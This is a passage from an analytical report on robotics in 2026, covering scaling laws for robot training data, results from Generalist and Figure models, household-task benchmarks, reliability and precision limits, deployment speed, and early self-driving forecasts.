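Robotics may also get its missing ideas from elsewhere. Some people argue that once AI can do all the work a person can do remotely, it will soon learn to run most machines. People who operate cranes, drones and robot arms from a distance become passable at a new machine within hours and proficient within months, so an equally capable AI should be able to do the same. According to one estimate in an online forum, more than half of the tasks in an economy built around heavy industry need no body, and only a third need movement and manual dexterity.

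Whether the conclusion holds depends largely on what counts as remote work. If remote work includes steering a robot arm, the conclusion is true almost by definition. If it means only office work, an AI could do all of it and still be bad at folding a towel. Supporters reply that such a lopsided AI is unlikely, because difficult office work also requires spatial reasoning and learning on the job. But AI in 2026 is lopsided in this way. It solves open mathematics problems, while the robot sent to a home in Beijing took an hour to fold three pieces of clothing.

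The argument also relies on existing robot bodies being good enough. When a person completes a task by controlling a robot remotely, this proves that the robot's body can do the task, though often slowly. An AI that only matched the remote operator would be just as slow, and would fall short of a worker in the room. Supporters point to people with split-hook prostheses, who have almost no sense of touch in their grip and still farm and weld. This is a good reason to think that intelligence can make up for poor hands in many jobs. Supporters concede that work done by feel in hidden places, and work with floppy things such as cables, would probably take longest to automate.

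If the argument is right, the companies building general AI will fund the research that produces the missing ideas about control and learning, and robot companies will get those ideas cheaply. A robot company might then do better to spend its money on durable hands than on another million hours of video.

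## Does more data improve robots predictably?

Before buying another million hours of video, a company has to judge whether it will improve the robot enough to justify the price. Developers of language models often make this judgement with a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error changes as data, model size or computing grows. Several groups have published such laws for robots since November 2025, and all of them show error falling smoothly as data grows. But they mostly measure error in predicting movements, not whether the robot finishes the work customers pay for.

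### The power law and its floor

The simplest of these laws comes from Generalist, the company whose engineer taught a robot to use a tape dispenser. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, gives it as:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

- **D** is the amount of pretraining data. Generalist counts it in action trajectories, which are recorded stretches of movement.
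- **L** is the next-action prediction error after fine-tuning on a given set of tasks. Generalist measures it on recordings that the model never trained on.
- **α** sets how fast the error falls. Each doubling of D multiplies L by 2^(−α). If α is 0.2, a doubling cuts the error by 13%, and halving the error takes 32 times as much data (2^(1/0.2)).
- **D_c** sets the height of the curve. Formally, it is the amount of data at which the error would be 1. Generalist's errors are around 0.003, so that point lies far outside anything people measure, and D_c is best read as a fitted constant.

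This α describes prediction error, so it need not equal the α for failure rates in the 20-step job.

If the formula held forever, enough data would bring the error as close to zero as anyone liked. A more cautious version adds a floor, like the one for failure rates:

L(D) = E + (D_c / D)^α

E is the error that remains with unlimited data. Suppose the error is now 0.0030 and α is 0.2. If E is zero, 32 times as much data would halve the error to 0.0015. If E is 0.0010, only the other 0.0020 can shrink. The same data would halve that part to 0.0010, leaving a total error of 0.0020.

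Robots almost certainly have such a floor, but part of it is harmless. Two people may reach for the same mug along different paths, and no amount of data would let a model predict which path the next person will take. Since both paths reach the mug, this leftover error doesn't matter. Other errors, such as those caused by missing touch data, may matter a great deal. A fitted E combines both kinds of error, so it differs from F, the floor on failures. A robot could have a large E and hardly ever fail.

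### Hours of what?

Researchers looked for scaling laws in robotics before companies announced any. Sartor and Thompson pooled results from hundreds of papers in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) and found that performance followed power laws in data, model size and compute. But the papers covered many robots and tasks, so a company could not use the pooled trend to predict how much another recording would improve its own robot.

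Lin and colleagues found in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) that a robot's ability to cope with new places and objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of different environments and objects it had trained on. Extra demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. So ten hours of data from each of 100 kitchens should help much more than 1,000 hours from one kitchen, though the total hours are the same.

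Generalist used far more data and came to a similar conclusion, that quality and variety matter more than volume. It pretrained models on eight datasets from three suppliers and compared them on the same later tasks. On dexterous tasks, the worst dataset gave an error 4.6% higher than the best. If α were 0.1, a company would need 57% more data to make up that difference.

Collecting varied data is much cheaper when people film their own homes than when a company sends its own staff and robots to each new place. This is a large part of the appeal of Index, the dataset that Figure collects through a phone app. According to Figure, 1,000 hours of Index include 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments, or about nine hours per environment. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used human video with about two hours per scene. This difference shows why total hours are a poor description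 of a dataset, though it doesn't prove that Index is less varied, because the two teams may define a place differently.

### Prediction error does fall

By November 2025, Generalist had 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. To find its scaling law, it pretrained models on different amounts of this data, then fine-tuned each model on 16 sets of tasks at once, ranging from building with Lego to packing fast food. Models pretrained on more data made smaller errors on all 16 sets.

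More data kept improving robots only when the model was big enough. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept getting better. Generalist calls this ossification, because a small model's parameters seem to harden and stop absorbing new data. The finding is compatible with the view that money is enough, since a company can buy a bigger model as well as more data. But a company that bought only the data would have wasted its money, and it could not have told from a small model's data curve that a larger one would do better.

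Zheng and colleagues, a team from Nvidia and two American universities, tested whether human video could do the same job as robot data. Software translated the hand movements in the video into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 moving joints. The team then pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and measured how well they predicted people's movements in 2,000 clips they had not seen. The results fit this formula almost perfectly:

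error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper gives D in hours, but that would make the error negative above about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. In this pattern, which researchers call log-linear, each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount, here about 0.002. Under a power law without a floor, each doubling reduces the error by the same percentage instead.

Each doubling of video in this range brought the same improvement, so the return on each added hour fell steeply. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours took ten times as much additional video as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Zheng and colleagues see "no evidence of diminishing returns" here, but that is true only if returns are counted per doubling.

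Figure published its own scaling law in September 2026. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, describes how the company trained four models on nested portions of Index, each portion twice the size of the last, so the largest had eight times as much data as the smallest. Model size and later training stayed the same. Figure used the results from the smaller portions to predict the next-action error of the model trained on the largest portion, before training it. The prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in error across the four portions.

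That is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, because many curves will fit data that people have already seen. Still, Figure predicted only one doubling ahead. A company could reasonably rely on such a law to predict how another doubling would change next-action error, but predicting the effect of 100 times as much data would be much harder.

### From smaller errors to finished tasks

Lower prediction error doesn't always make a robot better. Suppose people pass a vase on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A model that always goes left would get past safely. A model that predicts the average of people's movements would drive straight into the vase, even though its average squared error is half as large.

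Generalist partly deals with this by using a second measure, reverse KL divergence, which penalises a model for producing movements unlike those that people made. It reports that models with high prediction error but low reverse KL divergence tend to retain several ways of doing a task, which can help later reinforcement learning. So Generalist, which fitted the power law, doesn't always treat lower prediction error as better.

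In most tests so far, though, success has risen as error has fallen. Generalist compared models on real robots, using evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching. After fine-tuning on only 5.6 hours of task data, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. Pretraining reduced the need for task data, but the highest success rates, up to 99% on some tasks, still required more than 550 hours of it, along with all of the pretraining data.

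Zheng and colleagues tested their models on five delicate tasks:

- rolling up a shirt
- separating one card from a deck and sorting it
- moving fruit with tongs
- unscrewing a bottle cap
- transferring liquid with a syringe

The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. These scores include partial credit, so a robot that grasped a bottle and turned the cap three times would score 0.6 even if the cap never came off. If the average kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of the data, it would reach a perfect 1.0 at about 170,000 hours. That would be a small dataset by today's standards, but counting on this trend would be unwise because the last failures are often the hardest to remove. Zheng and colleagues decline to extrapolate beyond 20,000 hours.

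They also describe the prediction error as strongly predictive of robot performance. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on only five dataset sizes, and any two measures that improve with data will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. A stricter test would compare models trained on the same amount of data but with different prediction errors.

*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (Zhao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a buyer wants to know. Its model, E2EWAM, predicts both what the robot's cameras will see and what the robot should do. In November the team reported a log-linear trend in success rate as well as in action error, so each doubling of the data added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. They measured success in conditions that differed from the training data, as a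 test of a general robot should. But the model used only about 6,400 hours of data, and this trend too must eventually level off, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The largest public test of how pretraining affects how well robots complete tasks used Helix 2.5, a model Figure released alongside its scaling law on 17 September 2026. Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), announced the model on X and called the ability to work in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics". Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had a humanoid tidy the living room, fold towels and make the bed.

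The company collected no data in these homes. It also kept the toys, towels and bedding used in the test out of the data for the three chores, using an AI model to look for overlaps and people to check the result. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, copies the counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | Without Index pretraining | With Index pretraining |
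|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the overall rate without pretraining as 9%, though 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.

In these figures, an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, which was to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, to fold four towels and put them all in a basket, or to get both pillows and both top corners of the duvet into place and spread the duvet flat. An attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety or if the robot ran out of time, with limits such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. People scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding again for each attempt. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology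 site ifanr (爱范儿), adds that the evaluation was blind.

These rules make the gain from pretraining look larger than it would for single objects. Suppose there are 14 toys and the robot succeeds or fails with each one independently. To clear the whole room 40% of the time, it must succeed with about 94% of the toys. The robot without pretraining, which cleared the room 5% of the time, would have succeeded with about 81%. On this assumption, pretraining cut failures by about two-thirds, from 19% of toys to 6%, while success at the whole chore rose eightfold. For towels, the same calculation gives a drop in failures from 46% to 11%. These improvements are large, but less dramatic than the jump from 9% to 56%.

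"Zero-shot" in this test means only that the homes and objects were new. Figure had fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each chore on data from other places, then used that version unchanged in all 30 homes. The test is therefore good evidence that a robot can do a chore it has learned in a home it has never seen, but it provides no evidence that the robot could do a chore it had not learned.

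Figure also points out that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of Index, so the dataset wasn't mostly towel folding. But in a dataset as large as a million hours of video, 1.90% would still be 19,000 hours, nearly twice what Physical Intelligence collected in total for its first model.

A more serious limit is that the 9% came from a robot without Index pretraining, which started from random parameters and learned each chore from the chore data alone. Few companies would build a robot that way in 2026. Figure's own previous model, Helix 02, started from a model that had already learned from images and text. The jump to 56% shows that Index is far better than no pretraining, but it doesn't show how much better Index is than the usual alternatives. In the 30 new homes, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of Helix 02, which had learned from data collected in the place where it was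 tested. Helix 2.5 did so with half as much data for the chores. This result is impressive, and perhaps more useful than the 56%.

The scaling law predicts next-action error, not how many chores the robot finishes, and the chore results compare only training with Index and without it. Results with a half, a quarter and an eighth of Index would help a company decide whether to double its dataset. People could then start to judge whether more data would raise the completion rate from 56% to 90% or whether progress is likely to stall.

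*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), says two rivals drew less generous conclusions. Tony Zhao, a co-creator of ALOHA who now heads the home robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and said that useful work needs reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, went further, saying the numbers prove that learning by imitation does not generalise, because a robot that generalises should work everywhere, every time.

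Zhao's point is fair, and the robot is less capable than a housekeeper, but Ensslen's standard seems too strict. The robot had some successes in all 30 homes, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised the places it trained in. However, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), the homes still looked rather like well-lit show flats, and a cluttered family home might be harder. The robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in a demonstration video described in the same report.

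### An ability nobody trained for

A scaling law can predict a smaller error without predicting what the robot will be able to do. The best example so far is the model described in Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026. Someone records a single 3-to-12-second demonstration of a task and places it in the model's 30-second memory. The robot then tries the task immediately, with no change to the model's parameters.

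The robot succeeded 59% of the time on average over ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. The average rose to 83% when Generalist made ten small updates to the parameters, using about five minutes of recordings per task. The demonstration could come from a simulator, although the pretraining data contained no simulation. When people put two demonstrations in the memory together, the robot did one task and then the other, working out the movements in between.

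Generalist had not trained the model to learn this way. Its researchers had been reducing the number of updates the model needed for a new task, from hundreds to tens to one, and then wondered whether it needed any.

This result is evidence for the view that money and labour are enough. The model learned from ordinary recordings of physical work and, as with GPT-3, nobody added a special part or training objective to make it learn from examples in its memory.

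But Generalist also made several changes to GEN-1.5's architecture and training algorithms during its more than eight months of pretraining, and credits them with "step-change gains". Someone who thinks robots need new ideas can count some of these changes as new ideas, while someone who thinks research reliably produces such ideas can cite the fact that the team kept finding improvements over those months. Data and design improved together, so the facts fit both of these accounts as well as the one that credits more data.

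Generalist could separate the effects of data and design by training its original design on all the data it has now, and its latest design on only the data it had at the start. If only the original design then learned from a single demonstration, most of the improvement would be due to the extra data. Generalist's post doesn't include this comparison.

The work on E2EWAM shows how much design can matter when data stays fixed. Before building their large model, Zhao and colleagues trained small ones on the same 245 hours of robot recordings and tested them in LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with changes to lighting, camera position, layout and other conditions. A model that learned only to predict actions succeeded 2% of the time. Training it to predict the next few camera images as well raised success to 27%, and further changes raised it to 37%.

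One of those changes fixed a problem that Zhao and colleagues discovered during the work. The model was learning to predict the future in its own internal description of the scene, and it could make prediction easier by leaving moving things out of that description. A description of only the table and the walls is useless for picking up a cup. The team therefore gave changes over time more weight in training and ignored parts of the image where almost nothing moved. Each fix is modest enough to count as engineering, but nobody could have budgeted for it before finding the problem.

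The full model, with 1.6 billion parameters and about 6,400 hours of data, succeeded 84% of the time on the same benchmark. It also started from a vision model already trained on video. More data and a larger model probably account for much of the rise from 37%, but the small experiments strongly suggest that the design that scored 2% would have done much worse with the same data.

### How far the curves reach

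A scaling law holds only while the data stays similar in kind and variety, the model is large enough to absorb it, and the robot faces similar tests. Under those conditions, the case for predictable improvement in next-action error is now strong. Three groups, using different robots and kinds of recording, have found smooth curves, and Figure's curve correctly predicted a result in advance.

The curves cover narrow ranges, though. Figure's covers a factor of eight, or three doublings, and the one from Zheng and colleagues covers a factor of 20, or a little over four doublings. Some of the language-model trends that Kaplan and others published in 2020 covered more than seven orders of magnitude, or about 23 doublings. In the 20-step job, the robot needed nearly nine doublings of data to become reliable if α was 1/2, and 17 if α was 1/4. A forecaster using the published robot curves has to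 extrapolate over most of that range.

Extrapolating that far can easily go wrong. A power law drawn through the values of Zheng and colleagues' formula at 1,000 and 20,000 hours stays within 3% of the formula between those points. At a million hours, it predicts an error two and a half times as large. The published formula fits the measurements better, but it must also fail eventually, because it predicts zero error at about 3 million hours and negative error after that.

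Companies will soon have that much data. By September, Index was taking in about 35 minutes of video every second, enough to collect 3 million hours (before filtering) in two months, and JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours. If researchers train on these larger datasets and publish the results, they should find out within a year or so where the error curve bends. They will learn more about the value of the spending if they also report how often the robot finishes the job at each amount of data.

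## How far today's robots are from doing a job as well as a person

A competent worker is reliable, quick and precise, can keep track of a job that takes hours, and can do it in a place they have never seen. Robots in 2026 match people in some of these abilities, but usually by doing worse in the others. For example, a warehouse robot may almost never fail because its owners have removed nearly everything unpredictable from its surroundings.

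In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on 14 tasks. They counted only robots that act without a script or a remote operator.

| Stage in February 2026 | Handling objects | Getting around |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash | |
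| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items | Navigating underwater |

Only one of the 11 handling tasks had reached full commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan robot, for instance, picks items from storage at close to human speed, but it works in a zone without people and calls for help with items it can't handle. Getting around is easier because a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. Results since February would probably raise a few of these ratings.

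### GEN-1 and what 99% means

The most impressive of those results came in April, when Generalist announced GEN-1, a successor to the GEN-0 model behind its scaling law. It published success rates for three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (November 2025) | GEN-1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

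Each result took only about an hour of robot data. Before that, the model had trained on more than half a million hours of recordings from people wearing cheap devices, with no robot data.

The average failure rate fell from 36% to 1% in five months, while the pretraining data roughly doubled from 270,000 hours. Even with an α of 1/2, doubling the data would cut failures by only about 30%. Generalist also used more computing power, better training methods and reinforcement learning, and these must account for most of the gain. So GEN-1 is better evidence for spending on research and engineering than for buying more recordings.

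Generalist chose which tasks to show. It acknowledges that other tasks it tried fell short of a 99% success rate, and that some jobs need a higher rate. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds and fails 1% of the time fails about once every 20 minutes. The company fine-tuned the model for each task and did not publish success rates for unfamiliar rooms or new kinds of object.

The long runs are more informative than the percentages. GEN-1 folded 200 boxes in a row without anyone stepping in, which a robot with a 1% failure rate would manage about 13% of the time. It also packed blocks 1,800 times in a row. A robot with a 1% failure rate would do that only about once in 70 million attempts, so GEN-1's failure rate with blocks must be far lower, unless some failures needed no intervention. By a common statistical rule, 1,800 attempts without a failure put the true failure rate below about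 0.17% (3/1,800) with 95% confidence. That would be good enough for each step of the 20-step job, provided that Generalist didn't film many runs and show the best one.

### A hundred steps

Longer jobs require the robot to be more reliable at each step. If any mistake ruins the job, a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job in about 37% of its attempts (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90%.

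People make mistakes too, but they usually notice and fix them. If a robot does the same, the sum becomes:

chance of finishing = (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r))^n

Here p is the chance of getting a step right first time, r is the share of mistakes the robot fixes, and n is the number of steps. With p at 99%, r at 90% and n at 100, the robot again finishes about 90% of its attempts. Fixing nine mistakes in ten therefore helps as much as making a tenth as many mistakes. The fixes take little time, since the robot makes only about one mistake per job.

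GEN-1 already does some of this. When someone knocked a washer loose in the robot's grip, the robot could put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partway into a slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand. Generalist reports that these recoveries went well beyond the training data.

But some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be undone. If one mistake in five is irreversible, the robot can finish at most about 82% of its 100-step jobs (0.998^100), however well it fixes the rest. Rivière and Denain consider cooking especially hard partly because food keeps cooking while the robot corrects a mistake. The formula also assumes that the robot has a fresh chance of fixing each mistake, but a robot that doesn't understand a buckle may fail in the same way every time.

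There are few good tests of long jobs. GEN-1 put together kits of car parts for over an hour, but a mistake in one kit doesn't spoil the next, so this is closer to many short jobs than to one long one. The closest thing to furniture assembly that Rivière and Denain found was a robot at Berkeley that held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. A household contest in Beijing in August was more demanding. Robots had to break off from their chores to bring in a parcel, then carry on where they had stopped (Tao, 2026, *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*). If a person intervened, the robot got half marks for the whole run.

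### The Humanoid Olympics

The best-known test of everyday skill is *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 tasks that Benjie Holson published in September 2025. The tasks are divided into five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold medal. Holson picked tasks that seemed to need abilities robots lacked, and expected it to take a year or 18 months before robots could do the hardest ones.

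Physical Intelligence completed ten of the tasks in about three and a half months. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* gives the number as 11, probably because it counts an orange that the robot peeled with a tool, which the rules forbid. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned its latest model on less than nine hours of data for most tasks. The robot opened a self-closing door and drove through on its wheeled base, turned a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan.

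It succeeded only 52% of the time on average, and got 72% of the way through a typical task. According to Understanding AI, it took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. A version without pretraining on robot data never succeeded, and got only 9% of the way through a typical task.

Holson had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require a sense of force, but the robot had only cameras. He told Scientific American that a camera near the fingers can show how much the bread gives way under the knife. This counts against the stronger claims that robots need touch, but with a success rate of 52%, it is still unclear whether a robot could do such tasks reliably without it.

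One of the missing gold medals required the robot to hang up an inside-out dress shirt, but its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. According to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era completed the orange-peeling task a few months later. It peeled the orange without tools, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool.

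In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, with 15 new tasks that include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail and putting on a duvet cover. The rules allow robots up to ten times as long as a person takes, or 46 minutes for the duvet cover. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the tasks.

Some robots have come close. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes how two of the company's humanoids tidied a bedroom and made the bed in under two minutes in May. Making a bed is one of Holson's bronze tasks. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, robots had five minutes to hammer nails into a soft board, and crooked nails didn't count, according to 央视新闻's *钉钉固定、拆箱拆包……机器人从“能走能跳”迈向“能干细活”* (2026). Holson's hammering task requires a nail flush with the wood.

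Nature Portfolio's *博尔特也拦不住这届机器人，但它们还不会钉钉子* (2026) reports that robots hammering nails sometimes missed even when a person wearing control gloves directed every movement. Because a person was making the decisions, the fault must lie in the hand or in the remote link. More training data would not enlarge the gripping surface of a tool, which Karen Liu, a computer scientist at Stanford, said is too small for a robot hand to apply force easily.

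The unclaimed medals are weaker evidence of a barrier, because there may be tasks among them that nobody has seriously tried. A company that wants to sell robots has little reason to teach one to throw a yo-yo, for example.

### Speed, setup and human help

Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. They don't consider speed the main obstacle to using robots, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But 20 hours is only 2.5 times a worker's eight-hour shift, so a robot that is three times slower still does less in a day. Slowness matters less at home, where the owner can go out while the robot folds the laundry.

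The gap is closing quickly on some tasks. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for earlier robots, though Generalist gives no time for a person. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (July 2026) described a robot called G2 that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. At an electronics factory, the same type of robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. These are excellent results, but on single, repetitive tasks of the kind ordinary industrial robots have always done well.

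Claims about speed need checking, too. Rivière and Denain report that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours at 60% of human speed. That is about 100 seconds per napkin, so the 60% figure is relative to a person who takes about a minute.

Humanoids in car factories are less advanced. BMW used Figure's robots for ten months in South Carolina to place sheet-metal parts for welding. They moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the factory's 5G coverage. A BMW executive said the humanoids there were "still slower than humans" (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026).

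Robots in paid deployments often rely on people in the background. Ultra uses Physical Intelligence's models to run robots that pack online orders in American warehouses. In Physical Intelligence's *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026), Ultra reports that one robot packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when it got stuck. If that figure is a share of time, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could in theory look after 27 such robots, but fewer in practice because several may need help at once. Ultra also says its robots fit into existing workstations and start useful work within hours. If so, the operation is already close to an ordinary business, and the remaining human help adds only modestly to the cost per finished task.

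When a writer for Understanding AI visited a pharmacy warehouse in China in May, a robot from the company Galbot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, though Galbot said its newer robots were twice as fast. Staff had to train the robot for every new product. This took only five minutes, but a person could pick up an unfamiliar box with no training. According to Understanding AI, a robot's price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it, so a cheaper robot helps less than buyers might expect if setup remains expensive.

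### The curse of precision

The most direct measurements of what it takes to improve a robot concern precision. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a square peg in a square hole, stack slender blocks and roll a ball through a target. They trained more than 100 models, varying how exact the robot had to be and how many demonstrations it got.

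In each task the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations. This supplies the exponent α that the cost of the 20-step job depends on, at least for these simulated tasks. For the peg, α shrank as the gap around it narrowed:

| Gap | α | Extra data needed to cut failures to a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | about 64 times |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | about 175 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | about 5,200 times |
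| 4 mm | 0.19 | about 7 million times |

Buying data is a reasonable plan when the fit is loose but hopeless when it is tight. The block-stacking task was worse, with an α of 0.26 at its easiest setting.

Xu and colleagues then fitted a second law, for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a fixed success rate:

ln N = m / (P − c) + n

P is the tolerance, such as the gap around the peg, and m and n are fitted constants. The term c is the finest tolerance the system could reach with unlimited data. As P approaches c, the number of demonstrations needed grows without limit. For the peg, c was 2.35 mm and, at a success rate of 50%, m was 8.59, so halving the gap from 10 mm to 5 mm takes about eight times as many demonstrations.

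The law is least certain in its steepest part. It implies that narrowing the gap from 5 mm to 4 mm takes seven times as much data, but the separate failure curves for those two gaps imply only about twice as much. Xu and colleagues had to extrapolate some of the points they used.

Xu and colleagues also changed c without collecting more data. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85 mm, while changing the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrations came from a cautious program that paused at the hole to realign the peg, which made it hard for the model to tell what to do next. The replacement program inserted the peg without pausing. It failed about half the time at 5 mm, but they kept only its successes, and the model learned more from those clean examples.

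These experiments were run in simulation, with models that had no pretraining and no sense of touch, so c is not a limit on robots in general. Rivière and Denain cite a robot that inserted four kinds of rigid connector with 100% success, although it took 27 seconds for each. But the experiments are strong evidence against relying on the quantity of data alone for precise work. A better camera or clearer demonstrations, which take only ordinary engineering, may be worth more than any affordable amount of extra data. Xu and colleagues avoided judging models by their prediction error because it did not reliably track success.

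### Unfamiliar settings and the long tail

Rivière and Denain consider the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck. Robots have made progress on this since their review. Helix 2.5 finished 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes, and GEN-1.5 learned short tasks from one demonstration. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that coping with a change of background is basically "solved", at least for his company. He was less sure that a robot that had learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip could do the same with a backpack that has buckles.

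A backpack with buckles is part of the long tail, the vast number of situations that are individually rare but common taken together. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, from the newsletter It Can Think, argues that useful work usually requires success rates of 97% to 99.9%, and that the last few percentage points are slow to gain. Xiaomi, for example, took about four months to raise a robot's success rate at inserting a nut from 90.2% to 98%.

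As a robot gets better, it fails less often and so has fewer failures to learn from. To see 100 failures, a company needs about 5,000 attempts at a 98% success rate and 100,000 at 99.9%. Companies therefore tend to reach high success rates by making the task narrower, which leaves the robot with little to learn that would help with another job. This is a serious objection to Levine's flywheel, in which working robots collect the data that makes them more general. According to the newsletter, homes are an exception because something new turns up there all the time.

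Some evidence supports the flywheel. Weave, a company whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, gave its data to Physical Intelligence for pretraining. People then had to step in half as often per load. But the data came from the same task it improved, so this doesn't show that data from one job helps with the next.

Optimists can point out that Xiaomi cut its failure rate to about a fifth of what it had been in those four months. At that pace, it would reach 99.9% success in less than eight more months. A large fleet can also find rare failures quickly, since 1,000 robots making 100 attempts each produce 100,000 attempts. And a robot that can recover from mistakes doesn't need an example of every situation in advance. If the optimists are right, GEN-1 and the first Humanoid Olympics are typical of what is coming, and people who say a task is years away will keep being wrong.

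The pessimists' best argument is that the data for each task could cost too much. Holson told Scientific American that each step towards generalisation, such as a different table, different lighting or a different sock, seems to take about ten times as much data. A task that needed nine hours of data would need 9,000 after three such steps and 900,000 after five. At $32 per useful hour, the cheaper of the earlier estimates for robot data, that is about $290,000 or $29 million per task. A company could afford to spend $290,000 on each of hundreds of tasks, but $29 million on only a few valuable ones. Pretraining should lower both figures, because what a robot learns from one task can help with others, but nobody has measured by how much across a wide range of jobs.

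Holson takes both arguments seriously. After seeing what Physical Intelligence's robots could do, he cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He expects making them reliable to take much of that time, as it did with self-driving cars.

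## What self-driving cars show about spending on one robot job

Self-driving cars are the closest thing to a completed trial of the claim that money and labour are enough to get a robot to human-level work. A robotaxi does one physical job with one kind of body. Several companies have had billions of dollars and thousands of staff to put into that job, and police records show how well people do it. The trial has taken much longer than the people running it expected, and as of late 2026 it has produced one clear success.

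### The forecasts of 2015 and 2016

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, told an audience that his 11-year-old son would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years. "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen," he said. Understanding AI also cites two predictions from the following year. Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years, and thought car ownership would "go the way of the DVD" by 2025.

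Ford's and Lyft's forecasts were badly wrong, but Urmson's was closer than it looks. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about a year after his deadline. His forecast was nearly right for one city but far too optimistic about when cars could drive themselves everywhere, since teenagers who lived elsewhere still needed a licence.

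### Similar budgets, different results

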